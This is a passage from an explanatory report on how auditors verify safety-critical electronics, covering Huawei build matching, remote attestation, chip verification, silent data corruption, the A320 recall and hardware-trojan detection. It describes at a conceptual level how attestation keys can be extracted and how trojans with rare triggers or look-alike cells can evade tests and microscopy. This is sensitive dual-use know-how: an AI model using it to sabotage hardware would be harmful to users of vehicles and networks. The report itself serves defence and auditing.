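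By the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the centre had verified eight product builds. The board still gave only limited assurance, partly because Huawei was producing the matching builds through a special project for Britain rather than as a normal result of its build process. Too many versions were also in use. Four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the patches that distinguished them were so large that the centre had to analyse each version separately.

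The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* was more positive about matching. Huawei had met expectations for eight product builds during 2020 and had promised matching binaries for all official versions of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board did not repeat the phrase "limited assurance", and the NCSC expected to give better assurance if a new telecoms security law worked as intended. But the centre's work showed no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board had pointed out in 2019 that linking a binary to its source gives no assurance that the source is well engineered or secure.

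The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Careless engineering is enough to explain leftover files and mislabelled components. But a disorderly build process also makes sabotage easier to hide, because an auditor who finds thousands of unexplained differences cannot tell which, if any, were deliberate.

John Gilmore, a veteran free-software programmer, thought the criticism unfair. In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, Gilmore (2020) argued that few developers of operating systems or firmware achieved reproducible builds, and that even the volunteers working on the major free systems had not fully succeeded with any of them. He was right that there were no equivalent findings about Huawei's competitors, because the NCSC had agreed such an arrangement only with Huawei. However, the centre's standard was less strict than bit-for-bit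 equality, since it accepted easily explained differences. And if other companies' builds were just as bad, auditors should have had only limited confidence in their binaries too.

The 2021 report appears to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision to stop publishing to Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. So the public cannot tell whether Huawei kept its promise about matching binaries.

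By then the government had decided to remove much of the equipment. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to replace components in its products, and the NCSC doubted that it could still provide sufficient assurance for some of those products. In *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the government announced that it had sent 35 operators legal directions to remove Huawei technology from public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

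### Asking a chip what it loaded

Even if an auditor has used a reproducible build to match a brake controller's approved binary to its source, a particular car may be running different software because of an update, a garage's mistake or tampering. The auditor could ask the controller for a copy of its software, but the installed software would usually handle the request, and a malicious version could send back the approved binary.

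Remote attestation gets round this by having the chip measure the software before it runs:

1. When the controller starts, a small program built permanently into the chip calculates the hash of the first piece of software and stores it in a protected register. Only then does that software start.
2. Each piece of software does the same for the next piece before starting it. The chip never simply overwrites the register. It replaces the old value with hash(old value, new measurement), so software that starts later cannot erase the record of what came before.
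3. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs this number and the register's value with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the register with the value that the approved binary should produce.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The expected value has to come from a build the auditor has reproduced. Otherwise, a correct answer shows only that the car is running whatever the supplier released.

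With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip and its keys instead of the garage and the software in the car. The chip's built-in program has to measure the software correctly, the manufacturer must certify only keys held in genuine chips, and those keys have to stay secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract attestation keys from a modern server using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and connects to the server's memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false measurement. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a car's owner and every garage that services it have physical access to the car's computers.

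The measurement also covers only what the chip loaded. If an attacker uses a bug to take over the brake software an hour into a journey, the register still holds the approved value. The value also stays the same if someone changes a setting that the chip does not measure, such as the wheel speed at which the anti-lock system activates.

Proofs about binaries, like those for xv6 and Signal, do not depend on the compiler, so they hold even if it contains Thompson's back door. The proof checker is itself a compiled program, but an auditor can run several checkers built with different compilers.

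Each proof applies to only one binary, though, and the next update will install a different one. Even after AI agents have redone the proof, the auditor has to add the new binary's hash to the certificate, and someone has to compare that hash with the one each car reports. Updates also reach cars at different times, so for weeks after the supplier fixes a dangerous fault, some cars will still be running the older, certified binary that contains it. The hashes they report will still match the certificate, so the auditor also needs a way to withdraw approval from a version.

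## Design errors and manufacturing defects in chips

Even if a brake controller runs exactly the approved binary, its chip may carry out the instructions incorrectly because of a design error or a manufacturing defect. Chip companies look for both at every stage, but detecting sabotage requires other methods.

### From design code to silicon

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code specifies what each register (a small store of bits) should contain after the next tick of the clock. A synthesis program turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Another program creates the layout by placing the gates and drawing the wires. The foundry builds the circuit on silicon wafers, layer by layer, and cuts each wafer into chips.

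| Stage | Main check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design code | Simulation, with proof for some parts | Situations that nobody simulated |
| Netlist | Formal equivalence checking against the design code | Errors already in the design code |
| Layout | Comparison with the netlist | Errors already in the netlist |
| Manufactured chip | Electrical test of every chip | Defects that the test patterns do not trigger |

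Simulation is slow because a computer must work out what the circuit would do at each clock tick. A simulator that runs 1,000 ticks a second needs more than a day to cover one second of a 100-megahertz microcontroller's operation.

Formal equivalence checking proves that synthesis did not change the circuit's behaviour. The tool matches each register in the code with one in the netlist, then checks whether any combination of inputs would make the two registers store different values. For example, "a and (b or c)" in the code might become "(a and b) or (a and c)" in the netlist, which gives the same result in all eight cases. The tool mostly avoids state explosion because it examines only one clock tick at a time.

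To check the layout, a program identifies the transistors in the drawing and their connections, then compares the result with the netlist. Other programs check that wires are not too close together and that signals arrive before the next clock tick.

The equivalence and layout checks are nearly exhaustive, and an auditor with the files could repeat them. But the brake supplier does not have the files, and the chip company may not have all of them if it bought parts of the circuit from other companies. Both checks only confirm that each stage matches the one before, so neither will catch a mistake in the original code.

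### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when he got different results from his new computer and an older one. He traced the discrepancy to the division circuit in the new computer's Intel Pentium processor. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

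The Pentium found its answers one digit at a time, as people do in long division. It worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a negative digit could correct an earlier one that was slightly too high. If r is the remainder so far, d the divisor and q the next digit, each step calculates

new r = 4r − q × d

The chip looked up each quotient digit q in a table, using the first few bits of the remainder r and the divisor d. The method works if the size of r never exceeds two-thirds of d. If r is exactly at that limit, 4r is 8/3 of d, the correct digit is 2, and the new remainder is 8/3 − 2 = 2/3 of d, still within the limit. But five of the table's 1,066 entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. When a division reached one of them, the chip subtracted nothing, and the remainder became too large for any later digits to correct. Intel blamed a mistake in a script that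 copied the table into the design.

Very few divisions reached those five entries. Intel estimated that one random division in 9 billion would go wrong. A 95% chance of seeing an error requires a number of tests equal to about three divided by the failure rate, so engineers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions. At about 40 ticks per division, the simulator above would take 34 years to run them. A finished Pentium could have run them in under five hours, but engineers would have needed another source of correct answers to check the results.

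Intel initially offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. It later offered them to everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

The two-thirds limit is a loop invariant, like the one for finding the fastest wheel. To prove the divider correct, engineers show that every table entry keeps the remainder within the limit for all remainders and divisors that lead to that entry. This takes about a thousand cases, whereas the chip might have to divide any of about 10^31 pairs of fractions in double precision. In 1995 Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University showed that Intel could have found the bad entries with an automatic method of this kind. At about the same time, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division algorithm of AMD's K5 processor correct. For the Core i7 of 2008, Intel used proof instead of simulation as its main check on the part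 of the processor that does arithmetic.

Arithmetic is well suited to proof because everyone agrees on the right answer. It is much harder to specify what a chip should do when it enters a power-saving mode while a message is arriving.

### How many chips work the first time

Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, surveyed 604 participants for its *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Of these, 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, chips that customers configure after manufacture. Only 5% of the custom-chip group reported "first-silicon success", meaning that the first manufactured version needed no redesign before production. Siemens EDA gives the 2024 figure as 14.4%.

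If everyone in the group answered, 5% is 16 people. At the 2024 rate it would have been about 46, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in the mix of projects could explain part of it, since many 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of about 30%, and 24% in the survey before the 2024 one.

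In almost every project, the checks before manufacture missed a fault important enough to require a redesign. Such a fault does not endanger anyone if the company finds it and makes a new version. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. The survey also found that more bugs in FPGA designs are escaping into production. Those bugs are a greater concern for an auditor because they reach customers.

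### How many defective chips pass the tests

A speck of dust in the factory can break a wire in a chip or join two that should be separate. The yield is the share of chips without defects. Some chips will always be defective, so the manufacturer tests each one electrically.

The tester cannot try every possible state of the chip, so designers add a test mode that links the registers into long chains. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the chains, runs the chip for one or two clock cycles, and shifts the result out. This lets it test the gates between registers directly, without needing a program to put the chip into the right state.

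Engineers choose the test patterns using a fault model, a simplified list of what can go wrong. The most common model assumes that one wire is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Suppose a gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. To check whether its first input is stuck at 1, the tester sets that input to 0 and the other to 1. A good gate outputs 0, and a faulty one outputs 1. A chip with 10 million wires has 20 million potential faults of this kind, and software searches for patterns that reveal as many of them as possible. Test coverage is the share of the listed faults that the patterns reveal.

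In 1981 T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown worked out how many bad chips would still pass. Let Y be the yield and T the coverage, and suppose that all n possible faults are equally likely and independent. If each fault is absent with probability a, then Y = a^n. A chip passes if it has none of the T × n faults that the tests cover, which has a probability of a^(T × n), or Y^T. The share of passing chips with no fault at all is therefore Y / Y^T = Y^(1−T), so

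escaped defect rate = 1 − Y^(1−T)

With a yield of 80% and a coverage of 99%, the fraction of shipped chips that are defective is 1 − 0.8^0.01 = 0.0022, or about 2,200 per million.

| Test coverage | Bad chips per million shipped, 80% yield | Bad chips per million shipped, 50% yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 22,000 | 67,000 |
| 99% | 2,200 | 6,900 |
| 99.9% | 220 | 690 |

To ship less than one bad chip per million at 80% yield, the manufacturer would need a coverage of about 99.9996%.

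The formula can give a rate that is too high or too low. Defects tend to cluster, so a bad chip often has several faults and the tests need to catch only one of them, which makes the true rate lower. But coverage counts only the faults in the model. A stuck-at model omits wires that carry the right signal slightly too late, so a chip with that defect might pass a test with 100% coverage. Manufacturers use additional tests for slow signals and for wires that touch, and they may test chips both hot and cold. An auditor who hears that a chip has "99% coverage" should ask which faults were in the model.

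### Processors that give wrong answers without warning

In 2021, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes miscalculated. One core encrypted data incorrectly. Decrypting the data on the same core reversed the error and recovered the original, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A self-test that encrypted and decrypted a message on the faulty core would have passed.

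Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists three sources: brief disturbances such as radiation, subtle manufacturing defects, and undetected design bugs.

Meta's engineers described a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The software used such calculations to find the sizes of compressed files, so it treated some files as empty and lost their contents. The core handled many other inputs correctly. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the share of affected machines at Meta at about 1 in 1,000. Alibaba studied more than a million processors and found faults of this kind in 3.61 per 10,000, or about 1 in 2,800. The companies counted different things (cores, machines and processors), and each could count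 only the faults its own tests revealed.

All of these chips had passed their factory tests. Some probably developed faults later, as their circuits aged. Others may have had a defect from the start that matters only in certain conditions. For example, a poor connection might delay a signal by a few trillionths of a second, which causes an error only if the chip is hot, the voltage is low, and a particular calculation uses the slowest path through the circuit. Factory tests can miss such a defect because they are short and most of their test patterns don't resemble real programs, whereas a data centre can run real programs on the same chip for years.

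In 2025 Subhasish Mitra and colleagues estimated that at least ten times as many defective data-centre chips pass factory tests as industry targets allow. They want engineers to diagnose the faulty chips to find out why the tests missed them. *A Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks Approach for Predicting Silent Data Corruption* (2025) proposes using AI to predict which circuit faults would cause silent errors, which could help manufacturers decide what to test for.

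Many safety microcontrollers, including those used in brake controllers, run the same program on two cores and compare their outputs every clock cycle. This catches most errors that affect only one core, but not design errors like the Pentium's, which affect both. Brake controllers use simpler chips than data centres do, so the rates from Google, Meta and Alibaba may not apply to them.

The computers that let cars drive themselves are more like data-centre machines, because they use AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. AI training uses the same kind of chip, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* says that silent corruption should affect a large training run every one to two weeks. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults during language-model training and found that even faults in one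 place could seriously damage the training process.

Engineers often test whether software can survive hardware faults by flipping one bit at random. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) suggests that this test is unrealistic for graphics processors, the most common AI accelerators. The researchers used more than three million hours of computer time to simulate faults in individual gates. Most wrong results with flipped bits had more than one, and the errors formed regular patterns across neighbouring calculations. A product that passes the single-flip test may therefore still fail when a gate is faulty.

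*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes what such a failure can look like. Researchers aimed a proton beam at a chip that was classifying images. In one sequence of 100 images, the chip classified the first 61 correctly and labeled the other 39 "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. Its memory had passed a test, and the software reported no error. Many safety systems have a watchdog, a timer that restarts a computer if it stops responding, but a watchdog would not have restarted this chip because it continued to produce an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds.

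A better defence is to check the arithmetic. For a matrix multiplication, the software can add an extra row containing the total of each column. After the multiplication, the corresponding row of the result should contain the totals of the result's columns, so a mismatch reveals an error. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* notes that this adds much less overhead than doing every calculation twice. The check doesn't help if the data were wrong before the multiplication, so an auditor should also ask how the developers protect the inputs.

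### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of American accident records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. BEA, France's accident investigation agency, wrote in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings.

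Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The warning applied to one model of the computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. According to AeroMorning, the same computer was not vulnerable with earlier software. Regulators ordered airlines to remove L104 before each affected aircraft's next flight with passengers. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the recall covered about 6,000 jets, roughly half of the A320-family aircraft in service. About two-thirds of them needed only a return to the previous software, which took around two hours, according to RNZ (2025). FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed L104 to protect against loss of control in flight.

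Radiation can affect software because a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip. Daniels (2026) describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. Airliners typically use memory that corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect the registers and caches inside the processor. The main protection is duplicate computers, which can outvote one with an error. Software can also help. Daniels, who co-wrote DO-178C, worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, where the program stored three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy was damaged, the program could detect this and restore the value from another.

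Investigators have not confirmed that a particle was responsible or said which data the A320's computer lost or altered. The American investigation remained open, and its published account says only that Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European regulator EASA issued in July 2026, still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It adds that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators sharply enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

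SIDC's *Single event upset* describes a powerful solar flare on 11 November, 12 days after the incident. But particles from space also hit aircraft on ordinary days, so a bit could have flipped without a solar storm. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators mentioned a switchover and not radiation. The two explanations are compatible, because corrupted data could have caused the switchover or caused harm during it.

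Certification rules did cover this hazard. EASA published guidance in 2018 on how applicants should consider radiation effects, and a companion document to DO-178C lists more than two dozen software defences. Airbus had released no further details when Daniels wrote his article in May 2026, so outsiders could not tell how thoroughly anyone had examined L104 against that guidance. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect its data, but he says this is a guess. Responsibility for the software is also unclear. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin quotes a Reuters report in which Thales said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

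Going back to the old software did not stop particles from reaching the computer. If Airbus's explanation is right, the older version could tolerate flipped bits that L104 could not, so the cause was both a random physical fault and a design error. Matching the binary to its source would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a proof like seL4's, which assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. An auditor reviewing an update could ask whether the developers repeated their analysis of hardware faults for each new function. The auditor could also have them flip bits in both registers and memory while a test computer runs the new software.

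## Detecting deliberate changes to a manufactured chip

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip. Engineers flip bits in a test computer to imitate accidental faults, but a saboteur can choose a change that the usual tests are very unlikely to set off. Lenz, Perryman and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Potential and Limits with the Quantum Diamond Microscope*, distinguish a trojan's trigger, which waits for some condition, from its payload, which does the damage. In the earlier brake controller example, the sequence of sensor readings is the trigger and releasing the brakes is the payload. Some trojans have no trigger and act all the time, for example by leaking a secret key.

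Researchers focus most on the foundry because it receives the whole layout and its customers cannot watch every step. To find a change made there, an auditor has to compare the chip with its layout or with other chips. Neither comparison can reveal a trojan that someone put into the design earlier, for example in a licensed processor core, because the layout and every chip would contain it.

### Why tests miss a dormant trojan

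Suppose a trojan activates only when n bits take one exact value. A random test has a 1 in 2^n chance of supplying that value, so the probability that k tests all miss it is (1 − 2^−n)^k. The auditor needs about 3 × 2^n tests for a 95% chance of activating the trojan. The table assumes a chip that can run 100 million tests a second.

| Length of the trigger value | Tests needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
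| 16 bits | 200,000 | 2 milliseconds |
| 32 bits | 13 billion | 2 minutes |
| 48 bits | 840 trillion | 3 months |
| 64 bits | 5.5 × 10^19 | 17,500 years |

Four 16-bit wheel sensors together supply 64 bits.

The auditor also doesn't know which signals the trigger depends on. According to Lenz and colleagues, a circuit of only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers that depend on four signals. With half a million gates, there are more than 10^21 ways to choose the four. The factory's test patterns don't help much either, because engineers choose them to check the wires in the design, which don't include the trojan's.

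Functional tests work well against short triggers, and small differences between chips don't affect the results. But a saboteur who knows this will choose a longer trigger.

### Comparing power, timing and emissions

Even a dormant trojan needs gates to monitor signals for its trigger, and these gates draw a little current and can slightly delay those signals. An auditor can look for these effects without triggering the trojan by comparing the chip's power use, timing, heat or electromagnetic emissions with those of a golden reference, a chip assumed to be clean. These tests don't destroy the chip, and much of the equipment is ordinary.

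Clean chips differ from each other because no factory can make all its transistors exactly alike. Suppose power use varies by 5% between clean chips and a trojan adds 0.1%. A more precise meter would not separate the trojan's effect from this variation, because the 5% is a real difference between chips and not a measurement error. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Backside Optical Imaging* reports that a trojan's effect on power and timing can be smaller than the normal variation. The variation tends to grow as transistors shrink.

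If the foundry altered every chip, there is no clean one to serve as the golden reference. An auditor can address this by measuring a few chips, destroying them to confirm that they were clean, and keeping the measurements as the reference, but the confirmation requires a way to see inside the chips.

### Ways to see inside a chip

The methods differ greatly in how much detail they show. A micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a logic gate on a fairly modern chip is a little under 1 µm tall.

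| Method | Finest detail | Time and equipment | Does the chip survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnetic imaging | 5–10 µm | 1–5 minutes for 4 × 4 mm, with a specialised microscope | Yes, but its package may have to be opened |
| Infrared imaging | 1–2 µm | Several seconds per picture, with a modified digital camera | Yes, and it stays on its circuit board |
| X-ray ptychography | Transistors | An X-ray source the size of a building | Yes, apart from possible radiation damage |
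| Electron microscopy | Transistors | 23–53 hours for 1–2 mm², plus preparation | No |

Magnetic imaging shows where current flows in a chip. The operator places a small diamond on the chip and shines a green laser on it. Defects in the diamond glow red, and their response to microwaves depends on the local magnetic field, so a camera can map the fields produced by the chip's currents. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) were the first to use this method to look for trojans, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images*. The smallest trigger they detected made up 0.5% of the circuit. Magnetic fields pass through most packaging, but the image is blurrier when the diamond is farther from the wires.

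The method can pick up brief activity, and Lenz and colleagues used it to detect a circuit active for only 0.1 milliseconds during a 20-millisecond exposure. It also works on commercial chips, at least for finding faults. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) compared a faulty iPhone chip with a good one and saw current taking the wrong path. X-rays then showed a crack at that spot. However, the researchers work for the company that makes the microscope. A short circuit is also much easier to see than a few extra gates. On a dense chip, a 10 by 10 µm square can contain about 150 cells, the small blocks that make up its logic.

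Infrared imaging works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips' circuits through the back of the silicon with a digital camera without its infrared filter. An earlier method needed a laser instrument that cost about a million dollars. The chip's package must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many phone chip packages do. The pictures show the size and position of memory blocks and other large parts, but not individual gates.

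Huang therefore wants to combine the infrared pictures with self-tests. A trojan could include extra circuitry that fakes the right answers to a self-test. Designers can make the answers depend on what the chip was doing beforehand, so that faking them takes more circuitry. If the self-test is good enough, any trojan that can fake it will be big enough to show up in the pictures. Huang roughly estimates that this would be practical for a chip with features of 28 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

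Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* describes Huang's Baochip-1x as the first production-qualified chip designed for non-destructive inspection, and reports that users can check whether it matches its published design. Users can check the chip's large blocks, but they cannot confirm its gates from infrared pictures alone.

X-rays like those used at airports pass almost straight through silicon, so they show little more than a chip's size and the wires attached to it. X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs an image from the way a powerful beam scatters, can show the transistors. Few facilities can do this, so most auditors would have to send the chip away and trust everyone who handled it on the way back. Huang calls X-ray inspection non-destructive, but Bisgin and colleagues class X-ray tomography as destructive because of the radiation.

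The remaining option is the electron microscope, which many laboratories own. It images only surfaces, so technicians have to grind and etch away parts of the chip to reach the transistors.

### Red team against blue team

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested electron microscopy on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The team had the chips and their layouts because one member, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured.

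Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos, as the red team, altered the layout files instead. He made ten changes to each chip's file. In six, he replaced one working cell with another. In the other four, he replaced a working cell with a filler cell, which occupies a gap and has no logic function. Compared with the altered file, the chip looked as if the foundry had swapped six cells and added four.

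The blue team had to find the changes without knowing where they were:

1. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the layer with the transistors.
2. They took several thousand microscope images and stitched them together.
3. Software aligned the result with the layout file and cut out a picture of every cell.
4. Where the file showed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Working cells have vias and filler cells do not.
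5. Everywhere else, it compared each cell with a reference picture of a cell that had the same label, and flagged those that looked different.

The reference pictures came from the chip under inspection, so the team did not need a golden chip, only a trustworthy layout file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
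| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, the software flagged 367 cells, but only 7 were different. A person could check pictures of all 367 in a day, so the three missed changes are the bigger problem. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

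These results are impressive, but the chips were tiny. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, imaging a 4 × 4 mm area would take about 25 days. Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2022), in *EVHA*, aim to scan a chip of that size in less than a day by taking quick pictures of everything and detailed ones only where they matter, but they have not yet achieved this. The blue team also looked only at the bottom layer, so they would have missed a change confined to the wiring above it.

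### Cells that look alike

Ruhr University Bochum suggested that better images might reveal the changes the blue team had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out whether the microscope or the cells had caused the misses.

They took 50 pictures of each type of cell, lined them up, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of the pictures, which removed nearly all the dirt and noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions. For example, if 12 of the 16 vias in two cells coincide, the pair gets a similarity score of 0.75. A score of 1 means that the cells can't be told apart by their vias alone.

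Five pairs scored 1 on the 28-nanometre chip, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The highest score at 65 nanometres was 0.97. In nearly all of these identical pairs, one member outputs 1 whenever the other outputs 0. The average score was about 0.36 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the newest.

A sharper microscope would not solve the problem by itself. Dorschel and colleagues also designed, but never manufactured, altered processors that would have escaped inspection with images of this quality. Other researchers have described trojans that change only the doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. According to Huang, these trojans would escape ordinary electron microscopy, X-ray ptychography and infrared imaging. Special microscope techniques can make doping visible, but using them on a whole chip would be expensive.

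Designers can avoid the look-alike cells. If a layout contains none of them, a saboteur who swaps one in has to replace a cell that looks different. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from a 28-nanometre processor design, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An auditor with the layout file can quickly search it for the excluded cells.

Their improved software also found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three the blue team had missed. At 28 nanometres, it cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because it misclassified bright blemishes in the images as vias. They therefore recommend using both methods together.

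### Inspecting a sample

The electron microscope destroys the chip, so the chip in the car is never one that the auditor inspected. The auditor can only inspect other chips from the same batch. If the foundry altered a fraction p of a large batch and the auditor inspects n chips picked at random, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, the same rule as for failure-free testing. The last column of the table assumes 36 hours of microscope time per chip.

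| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy | Time with one microscope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | About 300 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 12 years |

If 300 inspected chips are all clean, the auditor can be fairly confident that the foundry altered less than 1% of the batch. A million cars built with these chips could still include nearly 10,000 with altered brake controllers.

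The formula also assumes that the inspection never misses a trojan. If it catches only half of the altered chips it examines, the auditor has to destroy twice as many. And if a saboteur altered only one chip in a batch, perhaps for a particular customer, the auditor would have to destroy 95% of the batch for a 95% chance of finding it.

Still, inspecting even one chip can reveal a trojan that is in all of them. A foundry prints each layer of a chip using a mask, a kind of stencil, and makes many chips with the same set of masks. The simplest way to insert a trojan is to alter the masks, which would normally affect every chip. To alter only some chips, a foundry needs extra masks, which are expensive. Ashok and colleagues think the expense could be worthwhile for a trojan that, for example, leaks bank details or interferes with military operations.

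They also propose a way to check the whole batch without destroying most of it. The auditor takes a magnetic image of every chip, and software sorts the images into groups without using any information about which chips are clean. The auditor then destroys one chip from each group. If that chip is clean, the rest of its group should be too.

The groups are not yet reliable enough to solve the sampling problem. In tests with simple trojans of various sizes, the software put about 37% of the images of altered circuits in the clean group, and about 10% for the larger trojans. The researchers simulated the altered and clean chips by reprogramming a single chip, so they have not yet shown that the method can tell a trojan from the normal variation between chips.

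### Whether factories do this

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a foundry secretly adding a trojan to a customer's chip. Steffen Becker, who worked on the 2023 study, described such tampering only as "conceivable". The attack would be an odd choice for most criminals because the chip takes months to reach a product, the saboteur cannot fix mistakes, and a foundry that was caught could lose its customers. By contrast, the attackers who broke into SolarWinds reached thousands of organisations by swapping one source file.

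The lack of confirmed trojans is weak evidence that they are rare, because hardly anyone looks for them. A dormant trojan causes no failures, and few buyers can afford to take their chips apart. If inspectors examined 1,000 randomly chosen kinds of chip and found nothing, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of kinds contained a trojan their methods could detect. No public survey seems to have come close to that scale.

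The risk to the foundry's reputation may not be much of a deterrent either. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one employee with access to the layout files could swap cells without the rest of the company knowing. Software updates cannot remove the trojan, which would make it attractive to a government willing to wait.

For a brake controller, the sceptics are right about priorities. The auditor should spend the first month on design errors and ordinary defects, which have demonstrably caused harm. The argument for looking inside chips is much stronger for military equipment or phone networks, where a single successful attack could be worth a great deal to the attacker. Inspection may also be useful even if it never finds anything. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's website bunnie studios, argues that a credible threat of being caught makes trojans a worse investment.

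### Designing chips that are harder to alter

A trojan that adds gates needs space on the chip. Most layouts have gaps, which designers fill with filler cells that a saboteur could replace without affecting the rest of the chip. Designers can instead use working circuits that take part in a self-test, which fails if a saboteur removes them.

The gaps between a chip's functional cells can also make inspection easier. Al Hasan and colleagues propose placing one cell of every type in these gaps, testing those cells electrically, and using images of them as a trusted "golden reference" for the rest of the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Backside Optical Imaging* proposes filling the gaps with highly reflective filler cells, which makes it easier to see with a light microscope whether any have been replaced.

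Filling the gaps leaves less room for adjusting the design, and it doesn't prevent a saboteur from replacing one working cell with another. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

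Another approach is to hide the chip's function from the foundry. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines a hardened layout with logic locking, in which extra gates stop the chip from working properly until someone supplies a secret key. The foundry doesn't have the key, so it is harder for a saboteur there to work out what each part does. But Huang notes that in the simplest form of logic locking, anyone who learns the key can bypass the lock with a few gates.

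Designers can also split manufacture between two factories. One makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a more trusted one adds the upper layers. A saboteur at the first factory can see hundreds of thousands of gates but not all the connections between them, and so cannot easily tell which gates control a vehicle's brakes.

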